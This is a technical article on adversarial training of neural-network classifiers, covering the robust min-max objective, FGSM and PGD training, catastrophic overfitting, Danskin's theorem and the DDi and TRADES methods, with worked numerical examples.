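# Adversarial training as a min-max problem and as a variational inequality

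## Worst-case perturbations and the robust training objective

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to its inputs do not spoil its predictions. For each example, it searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the changed example. Ordinary training reduces the model's error only on the data as collected.

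Adversarial training puts a maximisation over perturbations inside a minimisation over the model's weights. The conditions that a solution must satisfy can be written as a variational inequality, a single condition on the gradients of both problems. There are strong convergence results for variational inequalities whose gradients have a property called monotonicity. A linear model has this property once a formula replaces the inner maximisation, leaving only the weights to choose, and so do some other reformulated problems. Deep networks in general do not, so theorems about them need extra assumptions.

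### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns one of several labels. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier with weights θ does on input x when the right label is y. The classifier assigns each label a probability, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the right label's probability. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The number of errors is closer to what most users care about, but the error on each input jumps between 0 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative doesn't show how to improve the weights. Cross-entropy serves as a surrogate loss, a differentiable substitute for the error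 count.

Given n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), training looks for weights that make the average training loss small:

(1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Training lowers the average loss on the training examples by taking repeated small steps against the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives with respect to the weights θ. The average loss over the whole distribution D that the examples come from is the risk, E[L(θ, x, y)], where E is the expected value.

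A network can have a low average loss and still fail on inputs very close to the data. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, often too slight for a person to notice, and named the changed images adversarial examples. Robustness to random noise is a poor guide to robustness against these worst-case changes. On handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%.

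### The robust objective

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first define the set S of perturbations δ that the adversary may add to an input. Their main case is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, where each coordinate of δ is at most ε in absolute value, so each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of δ.

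They then replace the loss at each example by the largest loss within reach. The result is the robust risk, and training seeks the weights that minimise it:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

With n training examples the expectation becomes an average, and every example gets a perturbation of its own:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

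The inner maximisation attacks a given network by searching for δ with the weights θ held fixed. Training a robust network means choosing θ, which is the outer minimisation. Because no δᵢ affects any other example, the average of the n maximum losses equals the maximum of the average loss over the whole list (δ₁, …, δₙ). One can therefore treat all the perturbations as one variable δ, chosen to maximise the average loss that θ is chosen to minimise.

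The radius is a modelling choice. Mądry and colleagues use ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports results at the same two radii. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, also require every pixel of the perturbed image to stay between 0 and 1, so that it remains a valid image. The objective also assumes that the perturbation does not change the correct label. Mądry and colleagues object on this ground to an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, because an adversary who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover the digit.

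If training brings the robust risk ρ(θ) close to zero, almost no example has an allowed perturbation with a high loss, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. With cross-entropy loss, if the model misclassifies a perturbed input, some wrong label is at least as probable as the right one. The right label then has probability at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. The share of examples that an adversary can cause the model to misclassify is therefore at most ρ(θ)/0.69, or about 1.4% when ρ(θ) is 0.01.

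That bound holds for the population risk and the true maximum. A small robust loss on n training examples applies only to those examples, and an attack that stops short of the maximum underestimates ρ. The 2017 networks also did not bring the robust loss close to zero. Under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues ran, the MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 network 45.8%. Both figures are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack could only lower them.

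### A linear classifier worked in full

The inner maximum has no known formula for a deep network, but for a linear classifier with two labels, it has one that can be derived in a few lines.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x + b, where w is a weight vector and b a constant, so that θ = (w, b). The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels, is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). It falls as the margin rises, so the adversary maximizes the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

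A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ) = y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …). In the ℓ∞ ball each δⱼ can range freely between −ε and ε, so the adversary can minimise the terms one at a time. The lowest value of the j-th term is −ε|wⱼ|, at δⱼ = −yε·sign(wⱼ). Added up, the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights:

max over δ of the loss = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

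*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses this form for n examples, with b = 0. For other norm balls, *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) replaces ‖w‖₁ with the dual norm, which is the largest value of w·δ when δ has norm at most 1. For the ℓ2 ball, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w.

One of Feng and Paudice's data sets has two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1, and radius ε = 1/4. Reflecting the second point to (−1/2, −1/2) and labelling it −1 puts one point in each class without changing any margin when b = 0. With w = (2, 1), the first point has margin 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 = 1.25, and the second has margin 1.5. Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, the adversary can reduce each margin by up to ε‖w‖₁ = 0.75. At the first point, the worst perturbation is δ = (−1/4, −1/4), which moves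 the input to (1/4, 0) and reduces the margin to 0.5. At the second, it is δ = (1/4, 1/4), which reduces the margin to 0.75. The average loss rises from 0.227 to 0.430. Both predictions are still correct, and by the formula, no perturbation in the set can change either. At a radius above 5/12, the adversary could change the first prediction.

Compare a second weight vector of the same Euclidean length, (√5, 0), which ignores the second feature.

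| Weights w | Ordinary margins | Fall, ε‖w‖₁ | Worst-case margins | Average robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.25 and 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.430 |
| (√5, 0) | 1.12 and 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.56 and 0.56 | 0.452 |

Among vectors of this length, (2, 1) maximizes the smallest margin on clean data, and (√5, 0) maximizes it under attack. The two answers differ because the first point's second feature equals the radius, so the adversary can erase it, and a positive weight on that feature gains nothing at that point. At this length, (2, 1) still has the lower average robust loss because its margin on the second point is large. When both vectors are multiplied by eleven, the order reverses, because the point with the smallest margin then dominates the average loss. Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent on the robust loss, started from zero, turns towards the direction with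 the largest worst-case margin, provided that some linear classifier separates all the perturbed data. Here that direction is (1, 0). The robust objective thus changes which features the model relies on, as well as how confident it is.

The margin falls further as the number of features grows. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the weights average 0.1 in absolute value and ε is 0.25, the margin falls by 19.6. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to this effect, in which many tiny changes, each aligned with a weight, add up to one large change in the output. The error of the paper's logistic regression for telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The paper also derives the ‖w‖₁ term, but its printed formula multiplies the term by the label, which gives the wrong sign for y = −1.

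### Where the formulation comes from

Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied decision rules that minimise the largest possible risk in papers from 1939 and 1945. Robust optimisation, which has been studied for decades outside deep learning, applies the same principle to problems with uncertain data by requiring a solution to work for every value of the data in a given set.

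Robust optimisation was applied to classification before the rise of deep learning. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that training a regularised support vector machine, a linear classifier with a penalty on the size of its weights, is exactly equivalent to solving a robust optimisation problem. The min-max version in *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) differs from adversarial training in one respect. Its adversary divides a single budget among all the examples, whereas in adversarial training the adversary has a full budget for each example. A shared budget leads to a penalty outside the loss, while separate budgets lead to a penalty inside it, as in the formula for the linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, unlike the outside penalty, the inside penalty fades once the model classifies an example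 with a large margin.

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to train on adversarial examples, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of them into the training data. Their search for these examples was too slow for wide use, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which perturbs the input x by ε times the sign of the loss gradient with respect to x. This perturbation is the exact worst case for logistic regression but only an approximation for a neural network. Training on an equal mixture of the clean and perturbed losses reduced error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. Goodfellow and colleagues already described the procedure as minimising a worst-case error and as a game against an adversary.

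In separate 2015 papers, Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues wrote down versions of the min-max problem, but they treated the inner maximisation as too hard to solve and used only one-step approximations. Mądry and colleagues started from the objective and judged attacks and defences by how well they solve it. For the inner problem, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps instead of one.

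### Convexity, min-max and saddle points

A function g is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, that is, if g(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t·g(u) + (1 − t)·g(v) for all u and v and every t between 0 and 1. It is concave if −g is convex. Any local minimum of a convex function is global, as is any local maximum of a concave function.

The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in the weights for each fixed perturbation. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so the robust objective is also convex in the weights, and Ribeiro and colleagues use this to build fast solvers. The loss is convex in the perturbation too, and convex functions are generally harder to maximise than concave ones, but for a linear classifier the maximum is at a known corner of the box. A deep network's loss is in general neither convex in θ nor concave in δ.

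Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, writes the general problem as min over x of max over y of Φ(x, y), and lists adversarial training, generative adversarial networks and robust reinforcement learning as instances. The minimiser chooses x first and the maximiser chooses y in response, as when an attacker studies a finished network. In the max-min problem, this order is reversed. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the min-max value is always at least as large as the max-min value.

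A saddle point is a pair (θ*, δ*) from which neither side gains by moving alone:

f(θ*, δ) ≤ f(θ*, δ*) ≤ f(θ, δ*) for every allowed θ and δ

If a saddle point exists, the min-max and max-min values are equal. Let θ and δ each range between −1 and 1. The function f = θδ has a saddle point at (0, 0), and both values are 0. The function f = (θ − δ)² has no saddle point. If the minimiser chooses θ first, its best choice is 0, and the maximiser then chooses δ = 1 or −1, which gives a value of 1. If the maximiser chooses δ first, the minimiser sets θ = δ, and the value is 0. This function is convex in δ, like the logistic loss above.

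Papers on adversarial training often call any min-max problem a "saddle-point problem". Mądry and colleagues use the term for an objective they describe as non-convex in one variable and non-concave in the other, and Bao and colleagues follow them. The term does not imply that a saddle point exists. Robust training does not require one, because the robust risk ρ(θ) depends only on the weights, and a low value is useful whether or not those weights are optimal against some fixed set of perturbations.

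## How adversarial training computes perturbations and updates weights

Because the inner maximum has no known formula for a deep network, practitioners run a short search for a damaging perturbation and then update the weights as if the perturbed input were ordinary training data. The search can miss the worst perturbation, and even when it finds it, the resulting update can move the weights in a bad direction.

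### One training step

Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, sets out the procedure as a loop. Each turn of the loop updates the weights once:

1. Draw a batch of B examples at random from the training set.
2. For each example (xᵢ, yᵢ), hold the weights fixed and search the perturbation set for a δᵢ that makes L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) large.
3. Hold δᵢ fixed and compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
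4. Average the B gradients and move the weights a small step against the average:

θ ← θ − (η/B) Σᵢ ∇θL(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The algorithm then discards the perturbations. When the same example comes up again in the next epoch (the next pass through the training set), the weights have changed and the search for a perturbation starts over.

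Both the search for a perturbation and the weight update use backpropagation, which computes the derivatives of the loss layer by layer from the output back to the input. One forward pass and one backward pass make up one gradient evaluation, a convenient unit for measuring computation. Ordinary training uses one gradient evaluation per example per update, and adversarial training adds those used in the search.

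### One-step and multi-step searches

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the perturbation that would be worst if the loss were linear near x. With g for ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), that is

δ = ε·sign(g)

The search takes one gradient evaluation, so an update costs two in all.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each of them. It starts from a random δ⁰ in the box and repeats

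δᵗ⁺¹ = clip(δᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δᵗ, y)), −ε, ε)

where α is the step size and the clipping returns any coordinate that has left the interval from −ε to ε to the nearer end. With K steps, an update costs K + 1 evaluations.

A one-dimensional example shows how the extra steps help. Let ε = 1, and suppose that a perturbation δ changes the loss by δ − 2δ². The slope at 0 is 1, so FGSM moves in the right direction, but it overshoots to δ = 1, where the loss is 1 lower than at the start. PGD started at 0 with α = 1/4 moves to δ = 1/4 and stops there because the slope is zero. This point is the maximum, where the loss is 1/8 higher than at the start.

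The sign in the PGD formula is specific to the ℓ∞ ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) derives the step for any norm. Gradients at the unperturbed examples are typically too small for plain gradient steps to get far, so PGD uses a fixed step length α. Its step is the vector v with norm at most α that has the largest inner product with the gradient g. For the ℓ∞ norm, this is α·sign(g), and for the ℓ2 norm, it is the gradient rescaled to length α. The projection then moves the result to the nearest point of the perturbation set, which for the ℓ2 ball means shrinking any vector longer than ε to length ε. Cevher prefers the term "gradient ascent" because the steps increase the loss, and "descent" is correct only for the negative loss.

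Maini and colleagues use the same derivation for an adversary that can choose among several norm balls. At each iteration of the search, they compute one projected step for each norm and keep the one that gives the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 47.0% accuracy against the union of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, while simpler ways of combining separate searches reached at most 40.6%.

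For the ℓ∞ ball, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, where ε = 0.3, and 7 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where ε = 8/255. In both cases, the steps are enough to move a perturbation from the centre of the ball to its edge. This requires 41 gradient evaluations per example on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, compared with one for ordinary training. They saw no benefit in restarting the search several times within a batch, since each example gets a new random start in the next epoch.

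### Mądry and colleagues' experiments

The loss of a deep network is not concave in the perturbation, so PGD can stop at a local maximum far below the global one. Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of this by running PGD from many random points in the box around the same image. In every run the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. They repeated the search from 100,000 starting points for each of five examples from the evaluation sets. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

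However, the runs ended at different points, which were about as far apart as two random points in the box are on average. The angles between them were near 90°. Halfway between two end points, the loss was lower by a constant factor but still well above its value at a random point. So the loss surface has many separate peaks of nearly equal height.

From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients with respect to the input will find much higher peaks than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD is therefore robust to all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a system need only resist adversaries with limited computing power. The experiment gives the conjecture only limited support, because a hundred thousand runs of one method don't establish an upper bound on the maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated higher peaks may exist.

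Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show clearly how much the choice of search matters. These are the figures for their wider network, a residual network with ten times the usual number of filters per layer:

| Perturbations used in training | Accuracy without attack | Under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
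| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Training with PGD lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight points and raised accuracy under the strongest of these attacks from 3.5% to 45.8%. Training with FGSM did not improve accuracy against PGD. The FGSM-trained network did better on FGSM examples than on clean images. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, in which FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation itself. At a smaller radius, the loss is often close enough to linear within the box for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD, which makes FGSM a reasonable choice.

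On MNIST, an ordinary network had 99.2% accuracy on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. The PGD-trained network had 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% under a single 40-step PGD run. Twenty restarts lowered that to 90.4%, and lengthening each run to 100 steps lowered it to the 89.3% already mentioned. The restarts reduced accuracy even though the final losses cluster, presumably because a small difference in loss can change the prediction on an image near the decision boundary.

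Network size also mattered. The narrower CIFAR-10 network had 43.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD and only 79.4% on clean images. Very small networks trained with PGD predicted the same class for every input, even though the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. The boundary between classes has to go around whole boxes around the inputs instead of single points, and a small network may be unable to represent such a boundary.

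Only 3 of the 32 filters in the MNIST network's first layer affected its output, and each of those had a single non-zero weight, so the layer amounted to a threshold on pixel brightness. A perturbation of up to ε has no effect on a pixel that is darker than the threshold by more than ε. This suits digits drawn in near-white on near-black but would help much less with photographs, which may partly explain why the MNIST results are so much better. Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

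### Free and fast training

Backpropagation can compute the gradients with respect to the weights and the input together, but K-step PGD uses only the input gradient until its search for a perturbation is over. In *Adversarial training for free!* (2019), Shafahi and colleagues use both. Their method trains on each batch m times in a row. Each time, a single gradient evaluation provides both updates, one changing the weights to reduce the loss and the other changing the perturbation to increase it. The perturbation carries over to the next step. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

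This saving has two drawbacks. Each perturbation is slightly out of date because the weights have changed since its gradient was computed, and the network trains on the same images m times in a row. Free training is gradient descent ascent with simultaneous steps, whereas PGD training comes closer to solving the inner problem before each weight update.

Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to FGSM a year later in *Fast is better than free*. They start from a random point in the box, take one signed gradient step and clip the result. Each update requires two evaluations, a quarter as many as 7-step PGD. According to *SORA* (2026), they showed that the random start can prevent the failure that Mądry and colleagues had seen in FGSM training.

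### Catastrophic overfitting

The failure is now called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* describes it as a sudden fall in accuracy under multi-step attacks, to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. It occurs mostly in one-step training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes it from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images declines gradually during training.

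Cevher's CIFAR-10 results show both patterns. A network trained with FGSM reached a best accuracy of 42.64% under 10-step PGD but ended training at 1.49%, even though its final accuracy under FGSM was 94.22%. A network trained with 10-step PGD declined more gradually, from 46.74% to 39.90% under PGD. The best FGSM figure is only about four points below the best PGD figure, and FGSM training uses 2 gradient evaluations per update instead of 11. One-step training can therefore work well for a while, but anyone who monitors it with the same one-step attack will mistake the collapse for an improvement. Periodic checks with PGD on held-out images would reveal the collapse and take little compute.

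As the one-dimensional example above suggests, FGSM can miss high-loss points because it evaluates the loss only at the end of a long step. If the loss rises and then falls along the step, it can be low at the end but high in between. Training then has no signal to correct the bend in the loss surface. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) documents this in real networks. Some training examples had a lower loss after the FGSM step than before it, and a few of these "abnormal adversarial examples" appeared before the collapse, when the classifier was only slightly distorted. The work proposes penalizing the variation of these examples, which eliminated catastrophic overfitting in its experiments with negligible extra computation.

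Other explanations put the emphasis elsewhere:

- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse with a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to give a fixed response to a hidden trigger pattern. On this account the one-step perturbation plays the part of the trigger, which fits the label leaking that Mądry and colleagues described.
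- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* finds that after the collapse the network has lost almost all the features it had learned that several classes share.
- *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift of the weights that leaves no trace in the training loss.

These accounts may well be compatible, because a bent loss surface, a response to a trigger and a loss of shared features could all be descriptions of the same event. The loss of shared features could as easily result from the collapse as cause it.

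Most remedies change where the single step starts or how long it is. Wong and colleagues start from a random point, which spreads the training perturbations over the box, and a 2022 method uses stronger noise and drops the clipping. *SORA* also lists methods that set the step size by reinforcement learning, or for each example based on how well the starting noise aligns with the gradient direction. Others skip coordinates where the gradient is negligible, or start from perturbations saved earlier in training. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) proposes a common framework for comparing the many variants fairly. They are still empirical fixes, and multi-step PGD is safer when there is enough compute to run it.

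### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

Suppose the search has found a true worst perturbation. The training loop holds it fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s justifies ignoring this dependence.

For a single example, write g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y) and let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over δ in S. Let S*(θ) be the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. The theorem assumes that S is closed and bounded, that g is continuous and differentiable in θ, and that its gradient ∇θg is continuous in θ and δ together. The rate at which φ changes as the weights move from θ in a direction h is then

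φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of ⟨h, ∇θg(θ, δ)⟩

The proof bounds the growth of the robust loss φ from below and above. After a small step th, φ is at least the loss at any old maximiser, so it grows at least as fast as the fastest-growing loss among the old maximisers. A perturbation that is worst after the step had a loss of at most φ(θ) before it, so φ grows by no more than the loss at that perturbation. As t shrinks to zero, such perturbations approach S*(θ), the set of old maximisers, and the two bounds on the growth rate converge to the same value.

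If the maximiser δ* is unique, the formula becomes an ordinary gradient, ∇φ(θ) = ∇θg(θ, δ*), so the training loop can correctly hold δ* fixed when computing it. With several maximisers, the formula takes the largest of several inner products, one for each maximiser, so a direction lowers the robust loss only if it lowers the loss at every maximiser.

Mądry and colleagues overlooked this in a corollary to the theorem. The corollary states that the negative gradient at any one maximiser, if non-zero, is a descent direction for the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step along the negative gradient at an optimal perturbation raises the robust loss, whatever the learning rate.

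For example, suppose that the model has two weights and that two perturbations both maximise the loss. The gradients of the loss with respect to the weights at these perturbations are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The table gives the rate of change of each loss as the weights move in each of four directions. The robust loss changes at the larger of the two rates.

| Direction h | First loss | Second loss | Robust loss |
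|---|---|---|---|
| −(1, 0), against the first gradient | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| −(−2, 1), against the second gradient | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| −(−0.5, 0.5), against their average | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| −(0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Following either gradient raises the robust loss at rate 2, so it doesn't matter which of the two maximisers is picked. Averaging the gradients doesn't help either. If both losses are linear in the weights, these rates hold for steps of any length, so a smaller learning rate only makes the increase smaller.

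The vector (0.1, 0.3) in the last row is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1). It is the shortest convex combination of the two gradients, meaning the shortest weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If v is the shortest convex combination of any set of gradients, then every gradient u in the set satisfies ⟨u, v⟩ ≥ ‖v‖². A step along −v therefore lowers every loss at a rate of at least ‖v‖², which is 0.1 here. If the shortest combination is the zero vector, no direction lowers all the losses at once.

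In proving the corollary, Mądry and colleagues found that the rate of change in the direction of the gradient is positive and wrongly inferred that the rate in the opposite direction must be negative. That inference holds for a smooth function, but φ has a kink wherever maximisers with different gradients tie, and there the rates in opposite directions can both be positive. In the example, the robust loss rises at rate 1 along (1, 0) and at rate 2 along (−1, 0). Cevher gives a simpler case, in which the maximum of xδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and δ = 1 has gradient 1, but a step in either direction raises |x| because x = 0 is the minimum.

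### How much ties matter in practice

Exact ties may be rare in a deep network, but near-ties cause the same problem. Suppose the second loss in the example starts 0.01 below the first. The maximiser is then unique and −(1, 0) is a descent direction, but the second loss grows at rate 2, so any step longer than 0.005 leaves the robust loss higher than before. The landscape experiment suggests that near-ties are common, since it found many distant peaks of almost the same height. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, makes this point by measuring the distances between perturbations found from different starting points. These distances stayed well away from zero.

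Perturbations at two distant loss peaks can still have similar weight gradients, in which case it makes little difference which peak the search finds. Each update also averages over a batch, so decreases in loss on some examples can offset an increase on another.

A sequence of steps can also lower the robust loss even if some of its steps raise it. In the two-gradient example with linear losses, the steps start where the two losses are equal, and each step is −tu, where u is the gradient of whichever loss is currently larger. A step against the first gradient makes the second loss larger, so the next step goes against the second gradient. Over the long run, seven steps in ten use the first gradient and three use the second, the same proportions as in the shortest combination. Ten such steps lower both losses by t, even though individual steps raise the robust loss by as much as 2t.

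This behaviour is general when g is convex in θ for every δ. By the form of Danskin's theorem given in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the gradient at any one maximiser is then a subgradient of φ, the slope of a flat surface that touches the graph of φ at θ and never rises above it. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to every minimiser, whether or not it lowers φ. Training a linear classifier on one worst perturbation per example therefore converges if the steps shrink suitably. This argument does not apply to deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights.

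Two more assumptions fail for typical networks. Many of them use the ReLU function, max(0, u), which has a kink at zero, so the loss isn't continuously differentiable. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks form a set of measure zero, which training will in practice never hit. PGD also returns approximate local maximisers, and as Maini and colleagues note, Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to those. Mądry and colleagues respond by restricting the adversary to a smaller region in which the local maximum is global. That shows at most that the update lowers the worst loss within the region, and a higher maximum elsewhere in the box may increase. Their main evidence is that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training.

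### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues based an algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on the correct reading of the theorem. It computes M perturbations instead of one, takes the weight gradient at each, and looks for the convex combination of these gradients with the smallest norm. It then updates the weights in the opposite direction to that combination. If K-step PGD is used to find each perturbation, an update takes M(K + 1) gradient evaluations instead of K + 1, plus a small optimisation over the M coefficients. The guarantee of descent requires all the maximisers, and a finite sample can miss one that is needed to find a descent direction.

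On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that training was more stable. The accepted manuscript of *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports the early gain for networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLU and without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the current batch. This is the setting the theory covers. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one example depend on the perturbations of all the others in the batch, so the maximum no longer splits into a separate problem for each example.

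On networks with both ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training still does better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher, a co-author, concedes in his lecture that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice. The counterexample corrects the theory of the weight update but gives most practitioners no reason to change how they train.

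A later test on text classifiers was less favourable to DDi. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trained models to judge film reviews and attacked them with TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. The DDi model appeared to keep 56.5% accuracy, but its probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that they gave the attack little guidance. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant fitted on held-out data makes the probabilities informative again without changing the predictions. Examples found by attacking this rescaled model reduced the original model's accuracy to 18.4%, about the same as the 18.8% of a model without adversarial training. A PGD-trained model's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 58.0% to 17.7%. The test used language models and word substitutions, so it doesn't overturn the CIFAR-10 results, but a weak search can make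 any of these training methods look more effective than it is.

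## Other robust objectives

The training methods described so far all try to minimize the largest cross-entropy loss within a norm ball. This loss combines errors on unperturbed inputs with vulnerability to attack. It is also hard to compute for a deep network, and a perturbation that causes an error can have a lower loss than one that doesn't. Each of these drawbacks has led researchers to a different objective.

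### TRADES

A classifier can fail on an example under attack either because it misclassifies the clean input, or because it classifies the clean input correctly but some allowed perturbation moves it across the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the probabilities of these two events the natural error and the boundary error, which add up to the robust error.

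Reducing either natural error or robust error can increase the other. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the true label switches at every multiple of ε. A classifier that matches these labels exactly has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a decision boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

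Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, gives the two kinds of error separate terms:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of D(p(x), p(x + δ)) ]

Here p(x) is the list of label probabilities that the network assigns to x, and D measures how much two such lists differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes D as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when p and q are equal. The first term rewards accuracy on clean inputs, and the second rewards predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct.

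Suppose two networks classify an example whose correct label is the first of two. Network A gives probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for the clean input and (0.6, 0.4) for the worst perturbed input. Network B gives (0.6, 0.4) for both. The plain min-max loss is 0.511 for each network. In TRADES, A has a clean loss of 0.105 and a divergence of 0.226, while B has a clean loss of 0.511 and no divergence. A therefore has the lower total loss when 1/λ is below about 1.8, and B does when it is above that.

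The theoretical justification for the second term is that it bounds the boundary error from above. With two labels, let the classifier predict the sign of a score f(x), and let φ be a decreasing surrogate loss with φ(0) ≥ 1. If a perturbed input x′ crosses the boundary, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs or one is zero, so φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1. The expected maximum of this loss over x′ is therefore at least the boundary error. A standard result bounds the natural error through the clean surrogate loss, and adding the two bounds gives an upper bound on the robust error. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bound cannot be improved in the worst case, because some distribution and classifier come arbitrarily close to meeting it.

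The bound can be looser on real data. In a test on telling 1s from 3s in MNIST, it was about twice the measured robust error. The error and the gap between it and the bound were both 0.006 to 0.007, though the paper described the gap as very small.

TRADES is still a min-max problem, since the clean loss doesn't depend on δ and can move inside the maximum. However, gradient ascent can no longer start at δ = 0, because the divergence is smallest there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues start from a tiny random offset instead. The second term doesn't use the label, so it can be computed on unlabelled data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* combines this term with self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra inputs and the robust network learns to match those predictions under perturbation.

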